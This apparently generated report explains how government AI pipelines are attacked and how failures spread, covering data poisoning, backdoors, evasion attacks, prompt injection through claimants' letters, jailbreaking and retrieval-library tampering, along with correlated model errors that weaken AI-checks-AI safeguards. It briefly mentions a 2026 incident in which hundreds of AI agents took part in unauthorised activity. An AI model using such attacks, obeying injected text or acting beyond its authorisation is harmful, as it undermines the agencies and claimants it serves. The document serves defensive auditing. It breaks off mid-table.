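# Defence in depth for government AI: auditing and protecting AI pipelines against systemic cyber risk

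## What a government AI pipeline is and who attacks it

A government AI pipeline is everything an AI system in public service depends on, from data collection to daily use. It consists of the data, the model, the software and machines that run it, the tools it can operate, its users and its updates. An agency seldom owns all of these. It may buy the model from one company, rent computing from another, and supply only the documents and case records itself. An attacker trying to corrupt or disable the service can therefore target several parts, including some the agency does not control.

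Official inventories partly show how much of government now works this way. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lists 367 AI systems, from clinical tools to systems that help process benefits (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*). Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) analysed US federal contracts and found significant growth in AI spending. In Ireland, the national cyber security centre surveyed public bodies for its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (NCSC-IE, 2026) and judged AI adoption to be early but accelerating. Most respondents planned to expand their use of AI within twelve months, and few had any monitoring specific to it.

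These counts need some caution. Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the inspector general of the US Small Business Administration concluded in September 2026 that the agency must classify its high-impact AI uses better. An inventory entry may therefore understate what a system does. The Irish respondents also worried about staff using AI tools outside any policy, and a list of approved systems omits those tools. A figure such as 367 also does not show how many of the systems run on the same model or cloud, which affects how far a single failure can spread.

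### The stages, from data to updates

Suppose a benefits agency has a claims assistant built from common components. A claimant writes to say she has moved house and now works fewer hours. The assistant reads the letter, looks up the agency's policy on changed circumstances, drafts a recommendation for a caseworker and adds a note to the claimant's file. The underlying model belongs to a supplier and runs on a cloud service that several departments share.

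| Stage | What comes in | What goes out | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Old letters, claims and decisions | A cleaned and labelled set of examples | The agency, often with a contractor |
| Training or fine-tuning | The examples and a general model | A model adapted to benefits work | The supplier for the general model; the agency or a contractor for the adaptation |
| Supplied model | Text from the agency's software | Text in reply | The supplier |
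| Retrieval | A question and the policy library | The passages that seem most relevant | Policy staff, and anyone else who can edit the library |
| Hosting | Requests from several departments | Replies and logs | The cloud provider and the central team that manages the contract |
| Connected tools | Commands in the model's output | Notes and changes in case files | The agency's IT staff |
| Human users | Claimants' letters; the assistant's drafts | Questions, corrections and decisions | Caseworkers; claimants control what their letters say |
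| Updates | New model versions, software patches, revised policies | A changed system | Each supplier, on its own timetable |

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a set of examples. Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training for a particular job, here using the agency's old letters and the decisions that followed them. The agency may not fully control this stage, even though the cases are its own. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, points out that most organisations find it hard and expensive to collect and label enough data, and so rely on public or commercial datasets. The agency has even less control over the data used to train the supplier's general model, which it may never see.

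The supplied model comes either as files or as a service that the agency can only query. Files often need conversion before use, which gives whoever converts them some control over the model too. For example, to run a large model on cheaper hardware, engineers store its parameters less precisely, such as in 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Smith and Ingram cite research in which this loss of precision triggers hidden behaviour, so a model that passed its tests at full precision could misbehave once compressed.

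Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When someone asks a question, software fetches passages from the policy library and gives them to the model to use in its answer. An official who updates a benefit rate in the library changes the assistant's answers the same day, and an intruder with the same editing rights can do the same. All of this runs on the hosting layer, which consists of the machines, their operating systems and the software that carries requests to the model. On a shared cloud, the provider is also responsible for keeping each department's requests separate.

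The claims assistant is an AI agent because it can act through connected tools. The model only produces text, but a separate program treats part of that text as a command and carries it out. The program needs credentials, the passwords or digital keys that prove to the case system that a request has permission. NCSC-IE warns that agents often hold elevated credentials, and that an attacker who compromises an agent can take unauthorised actions, move on to other systems and copy data out.

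Both caseworkers, whom the agency employs, and claimants, who may be anybody, supply text to the model. The model receives the caseworker's question, the policy passages and the claimant's letter as text, and it cannot reliably tell which instructions it should follow. A letter can therefore contain a prompt injection, an instruction that the assistant follows as if its user had given it. Agencies can limit the effects of such an instruction more easily than they can keep it out of the model's input.

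Updates alter every other stage, and new vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker can use) may emerge after deployment, so NCSC-IE treats AI security as continuous work. Attackers can also use updates to deliver malicious code. In late 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package named torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. It had the same name as a component of the nightly build of PyTorch, a popular framework for building AI models. The installation tool preferred the public copy by default, so people who installed the latest nightly build got the malicious package. Smith and Ingram report that it collected usernames, network addresses, system files and the contents of users' home directories.

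### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually describe harm to a system using three properties. *Confidentiality* means only people with permission can read information. The claims assistant breaches it if a reply to one claimant includes another's medical history. *Integrity* means information and behaviour stay correct, and only authorised people change them. Integrity fails if a sentence hidden in a letter leads the assistant to falsely record that a caseworker has checked the claimant's income. *Availability* means the service works when people need it. Availability fails if the shared cloud goes down the day before payments are due.

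The properties are less separate in an AI system than these examples suggest. Smith and Ingram observe that an attacker who gets into such a system may try to slow it down or flood its operators with false alarms. If the claims assistant began to flag every second letter as suspected fraud, its servers would still run normally, but caseworkers would face a queue they could not clear. The loss of integrity in the model's judgement would cause a loss of availability for the public, and an agency that monitors only whether its servers respond would miss it.

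### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models and defences against them. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft of a new edition, SP 2400-102, which is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft uses "SI systems" where the previous edition used "AI systems", because an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in all official communications (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, 2026). President Trump considers the term "much more accurate", although it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, *Trump's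 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), so an "SI system" in a federal document may be fairly simple software.

The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle attacked, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Capabilities and knowledge matter a good deal in practice. A claimant can only send text and knows nothing of the model's internals, while an engineer at the supplier may be able to read and change the parameters. The draft's keywords include data poisoning, evasion and privacy breach, which correspond roughly to attacks on training, on the running system and on privacy.

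*Attacks on training* change what the model learns. The simplest form of data poisoning is label flipping: an attacker with access to the old claims marks some fraudulent ones as genuine, and the model learns to pass similar claims. A backdoor is more selective, affecting only inputs that contain a trigger. Smith and Ingram describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues trained an image model on poisoned pictures. The model recognised ordinary stop signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. In the claims assistant, the trigger could be an odd phrase in a letter. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably not reveal the backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

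*Attacks on the running system* leave training alone and manipulate the input. In an evasion attack, small changes to an input cause a wrong answer; in a well-known demonstration by Szegedy and colleagues, noise too faint for a person to notice turned a school bus into an "ostrich". One method of calculating such noise is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which way to change each pixel to increase the error, and the attacker changes every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction. This is a "white-box" attack, which requires full knowledge of the model. An attacker without that knowledge can use a "black-box" attack, inferring the model's behaviour from its answers to repeated queries. Attackers can also target language models with ordinary text, through jailbreaking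 (writing prompts that bypass the model's safeguards) and prompt injection.

*Attacks on privacy* extract information. In membership inference, the attacker tests whether a particular record was in the training data, often by checking whether the model responds to it with unusual confidence. If the agency fine-tuned the assistant on disability claims, membership alone reveals that a person made one. Model inversion reconstructs training data; researchers have recovered recognisable faces from a facial recognition model. Model extraction copies the model, which mainly harms the supplier, though an attacker can also use the copy to practise attacks.

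Smith and Ingram are sceptical of the mathematical attacks. Most of these attacks depend on gradients, which real attackers may not have, and an intruder who already has access to the system can often achieve the same result by ordinary hacking, such as altering the model's files directly. This argument seems right for evasion but is weaker for prompt injection, because an attacker can inject a prompt through a letter to a benefits agency without gradients or a break-in.

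The 2026 draft differs most clearly from its predecessor in its focus on attacks on agentic systems and how to mitigate them. It also adds a separate index of these attacks. NIST (2025) classified attacks along the same lines, and NIST listed an updated and restructured section on generative AI among that edition's changes. The new focus is more relevant to the claims assistant. A caseworker may notice a bad answer from a manipulated chatbot, but a manipulated agent may already have changed the file. The categories could still change before the final version.

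### Attacks that use AI

All of the attacks above target AI systems. News reports often group them with attacks that use AI as a tool. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, gives two examples of the latter from 2026. In February, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign with stolen passwords, and got into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). In June, investigators found that attackers had set AI agents to test malicious code against different security products to learn how it could escape detection. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that government agencies were contending with more pervasive attacks of this sort by the end of autumn.

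The distinction between attacks with AI and attacks on AI affects where an agency spends its money. An AI-written email that tricks a caseworker out of her password is an attack with AI on an ordinary login system, and stronger authentication helps against it. It doesn't help against a handwritten instruction at the foot of a claimant's letter, which is an attack on AI, because the claimant never logs in. An attacker could also combine the two by having a language model write several hundred versions of the letter and keeping whichever one works.

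### Who attacks, and from where

States and the groups that work for them are the best-resourced adversaries. NCSC-IE describes them as well funded and able to conduct advanced operations for both tactical and strategic ends. A foreign intelligence service would normally start with no access to the claims assistant, but it can spend months trying to compromise the supplier or the cloud provider if that would give it access to many departments.

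Criminals want money, and a benefits agency handles payments and holds identity records. Some start with stolen passwords, while others file a claim, which gives them a legitimate way to submit text to the model. Hacktivists, who attack for ideological reasons, can use the same route or try to take the service offline from outside.

Insiders already have working accounts. A caseworker can read files, a policy officer can edit the library and a contractor may handle the fine-tuning data, so each can do damage at a different stage without breaking in. NCSC-IE also counts unauthorised use of AI as an insider threat. A caseworker who pastes a difficult letter into a public chatbot to save time sends a claimant's personal details outside the agency without meaning any harm.

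A compromised supplier may itself be a victim, but it offers an attacker the most favourable starting position, because the agency expects and installs its updates and may have given its engineers administrative access. NCSC-IE gives the example of a company that provides real-time data to an AI system, where a breach could disrupt several public services at once. Attackers also move between these positions. A state can recruit an insider, and a criminal who steals a caseworker's password gets the same access rights in the case system as the caseworker.

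## How one failure spreads, and when layers of defence fail together

A supplier that sends updates to twenty departments can give an attacker a way into all of them. The harm from one intrusion therefore depends on how agencies are connected as well as how secure each one is. The claims assistant runs on a model and a cloud that other departments also use, and other systems may read the notes it writes. Such connections create *systemic cyber risk*, the risk that one failure or attack spreads through shared or linked systems and disrupts many organisations.

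### What counts as systemic

The World Economic Forum's *Understanding Systemic Cyber Risk* (2016) defines systemic cyber risk more exactly, adapting a 2001 definition of systemic risk in finance. It is the risk that an event at one component of a critical infrastructure ecosystem seriously disrupts services there, and that the consequences cascade into related components and significantly harm public health or safety, the economy or national security. The event can be an attack or another kind of failure, such as a botched update.

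Under this definition, a breach can be very large without being systemic. The Forum excludes the data breaches at Target, a US retailer, and TalkTalk, a British telecoms company, as costly but isolated. Suppose a thief copies two million claimants' records from the benefits agency. This is a grave loss of privacy, but payments still go out and other departments work as before. If the thief instead alters the records, and the tax office and housing department rely on them, both start making wrong decisions even though the thief never entered their systems. The Forum worries more about altered data than stolen data, partly because staff may not be able to tell when the changes began, and so which backup to restore.

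*Systemic Cyber Risk*, a Carnegie Endowment primer (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022), found no widely accepted definition of the term. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) looked for threats to 55 national functions, such as water supply and elections. The European Systemic Risk Board looked for threats to financial stability, and many insurers called a risk systemic if they could not insure it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which interrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast, might therefore count as systemic for CISA but not for an insurer. For a government, the relevant system is its public services, and the practical question is how many of them one event could stop.

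The worst cases remain hypothetical. In 2016 the Forum knew of no event that met its definition, and Forscey and colleagues judged that no cyber event had done nearly as much damage as the 2008 financial crisis. But *When digital systems fail*, a UNDRR expert report on a United Nations site, treats a large, escalating failure of critical digital systems as plausible and warns that existing governance could not manage its speed and scale.

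### Three routes from one agency to many

Failures spread most directly through a shared supplier or model. Forscey and colleagues use the term "contagion" for identical copies of a component failing at the same time, or nearly so, because they have the same flaw. In November 2021 researchers disclosed such a flaw in Log4j, a small software utility inside millions and perhaps billions of devices. Organisations struggled to find Log4j in their systems because it often lay beneath several layers of other software. A department may likewise not know that its translation tool and its claims assistant call the same model. Backups may have the same dependency too. The World Economic Forum gives the example of satellite positioning, which many systems use for precise time and many of their backups also depend on.

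Data and decisions can also carry a failure between systems that share no software. Suppose a manipulated claims assistant records a claimant's income as zero. The housing department's system reads the figure and raises her rent subsidy, and the tax office's fraud model then flags her because the figure disagrees with her employer's return. Forscey and colleagues call this vertical pattern a chain reaction. It can happen even if the housing department's own security is excellent, because the false figure arrives through an authorised connection. Repair is slow because the benefits agency, which can correct its file in a minute, must also find every system that copied the figure and every decision based on it.

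Third, a failure can spread because many organisations depend on the same few people for repairs. A team of volunteer programmers had to fix Log4j. They took two weeks to release a patch, then had to issue two more as further gaps were found. Public bodies in Ireland told NCSC-IE that they struggled to find staff with the skills to manage AI security risks. If twenty agencies need the same few specialists on the same morning, most will wait, and an outage that would have lasted a day at one agency may last a week at some of them. A failure can also lock out the people who need to fix it. When a maintenance error disconnected Facebook's data centres in October 2021, the network failure prevented the company's own engineers from reaching the systems they had to repair.

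### Twenty agencies and one supplier

A simple calculation shows how much the first route matters. Suppose twenty agencies each face a 2% chance of compromise in a year. If their risks are independent, a compromise at one agency makes a compromise at another neither more nor less likely, and the number of compromised agencies, X, follows a binomial distribution:

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(20, k) · 0.02ᵏ · 0.98²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to k = 20

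Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k agencies fail. The sum is about 1.6 in a trillion, so a government could ignore the possibility that half its agencies fail together.

Now suppose all the risk sits in one supplier that the twenty agencies share. Each agency still has a 2% chance of compromise, but either all of them fail in the same year or none does, so the chance that ten or more fail is now 2%. The expected number of failures is 0.4 a year in both cases (20 × 0.02), so a risk register that lists or adds up the agencies' probabilities will look the same.

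The shared arrangement may even look safer because compromises occur in fewer years. At least one of the twenty agencies is compromised in about one year in three if their risks are independent, but in only one year in 50 if they share the supplier. A government that had used the supplier for ten years would have an 82% chance of having seen no compromises, so a perfect record would be weak evidence of safety.

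Real cases usually fall between these extremes. Some of each agency's risk is specific to that agency, such as the risk from a careless administrator, and a compromised supplier may not expose all its customers. But even a small shared risk is enough to account for most of the chance of a mass failure. If only 0.1 percentage points of each agency's 2% risk came from the common supplier, the chance of a mass failure would still be about one in a thousand, roughly 600 million times the chance if the agencies failed independently. An auditor therefore learns more from finding the shared risk than from refining the estimate for any one agency.

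### Three safeguards and one weakness

The same reasoning applies to safeguards within one agency. Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that an attacker who defeats one still meets another. The claims assistant might have a filter that screens incoming letters, a model that its supplier trained to ignore instructions in letters, and a checker that reviews the assistant's actions. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks get through all three.

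Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when several systems or safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same thing. Suppose that 2% of attacks defeat all three layers for a shared reason, for instance because all three handle text in a rare language badly. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so among the remaining 98% of attacks it must miss (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 8.2%. If the layers are independent for those attacks, the share that gets through is:

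0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%

That is about twenty times the figure for independent layers, although no layer has become worse. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the total only to about 2.00%, compared with 0.01% if all four layers were independent.

The general formula uses conditional probabilities. Write M₁, M₂ and M₃ for the events that each layer misses an attack:

P(all miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂)

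The vertical bar means "given that". Multiplying the three separate miss rates is correct only if a miss at one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss at later layers. In the example, the first layer misses 10% of attacks, the second misses 27% of those that reach it, and the third misses 77% of what remains. The third layer would stop nine attacks in ten if tested alone, but it stops fewer than one in four after the other two have removed the easy cases. To measure how often all the layers fail together, a tester has to send the same attacks through all of them and count how many get past every one.

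Safeguards built from AI models can easily share a weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one generative model writes, defends and tests. If the model tends to miss a flaw when it writes code, it also tends to miss that flaw when it reviews or attacks the code, so the three stages may provide little more protection than one.

The calculation so far assumes that attacks arrive at random, which is reasonable for storms or worn-out disks but not for people, who choose their attacks. Someone who discovers one of the 2% of attacks that defeat every layer can keep sending it, and nearly every attempt will get through. Forscey and colleagues make the same point about whole economies, where a patient opponent looks for places where risk is concentrated and can make an improbable sequence of events nearly certain. A weakness shared by many agencies also justifies months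 of work that a single agency would not. A miss rate from a fixed list of test attacks can therefore badly understate the danger from an adaptive attack, which someone designs with the defence in mind.

### The CSIRO framework

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a framework to explain how a compromise turns into a wider crisis. The researchers, from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 226 sources on AI and critical infrastructure and sorted the mechanisms they found into five "risk dynamics". They illustrate these with a scenario about an electricity grid.

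| Risk dynamic | What it covers | In the grid scenario | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New means of attack and defence that AI provides | An attacker uses AI to tailor the manipulation | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | Entry through data, models and suppliers | The attacker corrupts a document source or model update | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | Spread through shared models, data and automated decisions | Other tools reuse the wrong information | 23 |
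| Control authority | Whether people can still steer the outcome | A hurried operator accepts the assistant's advice | 40 |
| Response capacity | Ability to detect, contain and recover | Staff diagnose the problem late, and it is unclear whether vendor or operator must act | 35 |

In the scenario, a company that runs high-voltage lines buys an AI assistant to help with incidents and maintenance planning. The assistant retrieves engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and vendor advisories. During a stressful period, an attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The operator, facing a flood of alerts, approves it because it seems to follow procedure. The action changes protection settings or assumptions about power supply in ways that put more stress on neighbouring systems, though it breaks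 no equipment directly. Meanwhile, automated tools that reuse the same bad information delay containment.

A taxonomy of attacks would correctly label parts of this event as data poisoning or prompt injection, but it would leave out the tired operator, the tools that copied the error and the argument with the vendor, each of which made the damage worse. An agency could use the five headings to ask who else reads its claims assistant's notes, and whether a caseworker with sixty files to clear would really reject a draft. Thapa and colleagues conclude that the best defences usually involve limits on authority, better visibility and prepared procedures, and are rarely changes to the model alone.

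The study is a qualitative synthesis and provides no probabilities. The researchers chose the five headings and fifty guiding questions before they coded the sources, which largely determined how many dynamics the review would find. They acknowledge that this may have favoured evidence that fits the framework. The grid scenario is hypothetical. The source counts overlap, since one source can fall under several headings, and they measure what researchers have written about rather than how often incidents occur. Cross-system propagation, the dynamic most relevant to systemic risk, has the fewest sources, and Thapa and colleagues describe the evidence for it as sparse.

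### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

If an agency has one company's model check another's, how well this protects against a common-cause failure depends on how often the two models fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

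Models from the same company made more similar errors than models from different companies. More surprisingly, accurate models made more similar errors than weak ones did, even across companies. This makes it less reliable to check one model's output with another, which is a common practice. When Kim and colleagues used a strong model to grade weaker ones, it gave them too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

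Two more recent papers also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. If fifteen models made errors independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time even if each model were only 75% accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events catch all forecasters out, but the figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

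Researchers disagree about how much of this reflects real similarity between models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with the 2025 study, points out that two unrelated students will both fail a very hard question. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same kind of data with a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is. Much of the apparent correlation then disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. A second experiment made this result harder to interpret. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, because the method treated their shared mistakes as evidence that the questions were hard. The correlation rose as they added models from other companies. They could not determine whether hard questions or real similarity explained the shared mistakes in their main dataset.

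For an agency that wants a second check, this dispute matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the case itself is hard, a third model probably won't help, but a caseworker might. If the models learned the same error from similar training data, a sufficiently different model could catch it. The cause doesn't change the conditional formula, which depends only on how often the checker misses what the first model missed, and a hard case that defeats both models does the same damage as a bias they share.

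*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), a study of 38 models, argues that the number of providers or model families is a poor guide to whether models will fail together. The study estimated how differently two models write by comparing how well their answers compress together and separately. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability. This gain is useful, but the models' failures were still far from independent. The tests did not cover agents with tools, although the paper cites the Hugging Face breach of 2026, in which hundreds of agents took part in unauthorised activity and few refused.

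All these measurements except the last example concern ordinary mistakes, whereas an attacker searches for mistakes deliberately. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes a measure better suited to security, which is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a given share of a pool of models. If one attack defeats nine models out of ten, the pool is hardly more diverse than a single model. The paper focuses mainly on distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, because the smaller model can inherit the larger one's flaws. Two departments could therefore buy small models from different resellers and get the same hidden weakness, because both models were distilled from the same larger one.

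### How concentrated government's suppliers are

Public records show supplier concentration but don't measure it well. The US federal inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 AI uses across 56 agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Microsoft dominated among the suppliers that agencies named, with 102 uses of its Copilot assistant, and Anthropic's Claude appeared 25 times (GovExec, 2026). Taken at face value, 102 uses is under 3% of the total.

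That percentage almost certainly understates dependence. Agencies filled in the vendor field for only 115 of the 445 systems they classed as high-impact, according to *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, and some of those entries are placeholders such as "Not available". The field also records only the company that sold the system, which may have built it on another company's model and rented a third company's cloud. Systems from a hundred different vendors could therefore all stop working if they rely on the same data centre and it fails.

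Claude's place in the inventory also shows that a common cause of failure need not be a cyber event. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with the company and stop using its software. The order applied to every agency that relied on Claude, however good its security was.

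In Britain the dependence is clearest for cloud and office software. *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that nearly every public body relies on the large US cloud companies. Up to 99% of civil servants use Microsoft for communications, according to parliamentary figures in *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026). Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, told Breese that the government's efforts to build domestic technology had concentrated on AI and somewhat neglected the cloud. An agency that switched to a British AI model hosted on the same US cloud would still lose its service when the cloud failed.

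In an internal memo of 2 November 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told the agency's leaders to prioritise understanding risky interdependencies between critical infrastructure systems and reducing systemic vulnerabilities (Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*).

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The best-known recent example of one cause with many victims was an accident involving a security product. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a US company, sent a faulty update to Falcon, software that many large organisations install on their Windows computers to detect attacks. The computers crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the failure hit 8.5 million machines, under 1% of all Windows machines. But many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres, because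 these are the organisations that buy this kind of protection.

This was contagion in Forscey and colleagues' sense, and it fits the Forum's definition fairly well, since airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The victims had not each made a separate mistake. An auditor assessing each hospital separately would probably have counted Falcon as a strength.

CrowdStrike's own checks also failed for the same reason as each other. The company's later analysis found that the new type of update defined 21 input fields, while the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's testers had allowed any value in the last field, so the software never needed to read it and the mismatch stayed hidden. The program that validated updates also assumed that all 21 inputs would be present. CrowdStrike then sent the file to customers without first releasing it to a small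 group, a step that would have been a different kind of safeguard.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but recovery took days in some places. Computers that failed to start could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and every affected organisation needed its technicians in the same week.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, similar-looking failures surfaced within days of each other at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the failures appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or the work of attackers. Andersen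 said CISA had found no sign of malicious cyber activity in the FAA failure, which grounded flights (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*).

Several major outages close together are weak evidence of a common cause. If major outages happened independently at an average of one a week, a calendar week with five or more would occur in about one year out of six. The true average is unknown, and people tend to notice a bad week and forget the many quiet ones.

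The outages may still be indirectly connected. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that AI tools are uncovering new vulnerabilities and that organisations are racing to patch them, which can itself cause faults. Hurried patching at many companies would make outages more frequent everywhere, even if no single fault linked them. To show that this happened in November, investigators would need to find the cause of each outage and compare the rate of failed patches with earlier months. On present evidence, the cluster as a whole does not count as a systemic event.

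Sources disagree on when the Microsoft outage began. Grantham-Philips and colleagues give 11 November, while The Straits Times' *Outlook outage* (2026) gives the early hours of 13 November in Singapore and says email was down for nearly 20 hours. In Britain almost all National Health Service trusts had email outages, and hospitals cancelled some operations, including caesareans, according to Breese. Police forces could not receive crime reports online, and courts cancelled or delayed hearings. Microsoft blamed a technical problem in its network infrastructure. Ian Murray, a government minister, told Parliament the outage had no major impact on critical services, but he admitted a longer one could have been more serious.

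Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, went down together with Outlook and Teams. A department that had planned to organise work over email if its AI assistant failed would have lost both at once.

### The case for and against more suppliers

After the outage, several commentators called for more diverse suppliers. Christopher Marcum, a former White House policy official, argued in FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026) that the outage had shown the danger of depending on one vendor. Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, a European think tank, told Breese that a government could not leave Microsoft and Amazon quickly but could spread critical infrastructure across a few more cloud providers. France has followed such a policy for years, and its public servants can use La Suite, open-source office tools that the state develops itself.

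The effect of adding a supplier depends on how an agency uses it. Suppose the government divides its twenty agencies between two independent suppliers, each with a 2% chance of being compromised each year.

| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | Chance that ten or more agencies fail | Chance that all twenty fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent agencies | 0.4 | 1.6 in a trillion | Practically zero |
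| Two suppliers, ten agencies each | 0.4 | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| One supplier for all twenty | 0.4 | 2% | 2% |

The division makes losing all twenty agencies at once fifty times less likely, but it almost doubles the chance of losing ten. It is worthwhile only if losing twenty is more than twice as bad as losing ten. That is plausible where the affected agencies compete for the same incident responders, or where citizens who cannot reach one department could turn to another that is still running. It may well be false for a minor internal tool.

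The case for two suppliers is weaker once the extra work of running two systems is included. Each supplier brings its own software to patch, contracts to check and staff accounts to protect, and a government with few AI security specialists must divide them between the two. If this raised each supplier's yearly risk from 2% to 3%, the expected number of failures would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and a total failure would have to be about three times as bad as a failure half its size to justify using two suppliers. The alternative supplier may also be worse. Powell, who favours more domestic capacity, said that for now there isn't necessarily a British product good enough to buy.

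Each agency could instead keep both suppliers ready, so that either can run the service alone. An outage then stops the service only if both fail, which has a 0.04% chance of happening. But confidentiality is weaker because both suppliers now need the claimants' records, and the chance that at least one of them suffers a breach is 3.96%. An agency can limit this loss of confidentiality by giving the backup supplier only the data needed for urgent payments.

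Both calculations assume that the suppliers are independent. If half a percentage point of each supplier's 2% came from a cloud they both rent, the chance of losing both would be about 0.52%, thirteen times the figure for independent suppliers. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that independence is particularly doubtful when a second language model is used to catch the first one's mistakes. A second model is a better precaution against an outage or a cancelled contract, provided it runs on different infrastructure.

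There is also a case for deliberately using a single model. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against assuming that a shared algorithm is dangerous from a quick analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy a uniform crop. Writing about decisions such as hiring and lending, they doubt that a shared algorithm makes a person more likely to be shut out everywhere. Their argument concerns fairness and does not address the worry about attackers, but it is relevant to a benefits system, where two regional offices using different models may give different answers to claimants in identical circumstances.

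For the claims assistant, the best place for diversity is probably the fallback, the prepared way to continue without the assistant. Paper forms and a fixed rule for urgent payments share no model or cloud with the assistant, and they cost less to secure than a second AI system. They would still need caseworkers who remember how to use them and a contact list stored outside Outlook.

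## Protecting training data and reference documents from tampering

An attacker could tamper with both the training data that shaped the claims assistant's model and the policy library that the assistant searches for each answer. *Data poisoning* means planting or altering data so that a model trained on it, or an assistant that reads it, behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoned training data changes the model itself, while a planted library document corrupts the assistant's answers without changing the model.

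### How the two attacks work

Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of examples, and poisoned examples affect them in the same way as clean ones. If a few hundred documents pair an odd phrase with a particular response, each one makes the model more likely to give that response after that phrase. Clean documents hardly ever contain the phrase, so they probably do little to reverse the change.

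A planted document works without any retraining. Retrieval software commonly converts each passage in the library into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest. Suppose an intruder adds a page to the policy library saying that claimants who move house must reapply from the beginning. When a caseworker asks about a change of address, the software may fetch this page and the model may repeat its false rule. As *ToxicRAG* (2026) points out, both steps have to happen:

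P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved)

The attack fails if the software fetches ten passages and the planted page ranks eleventh, or if the model bases its answer on the genuine pages instead.

| | Poisoned training data | Planted library document |
|---|---|---|
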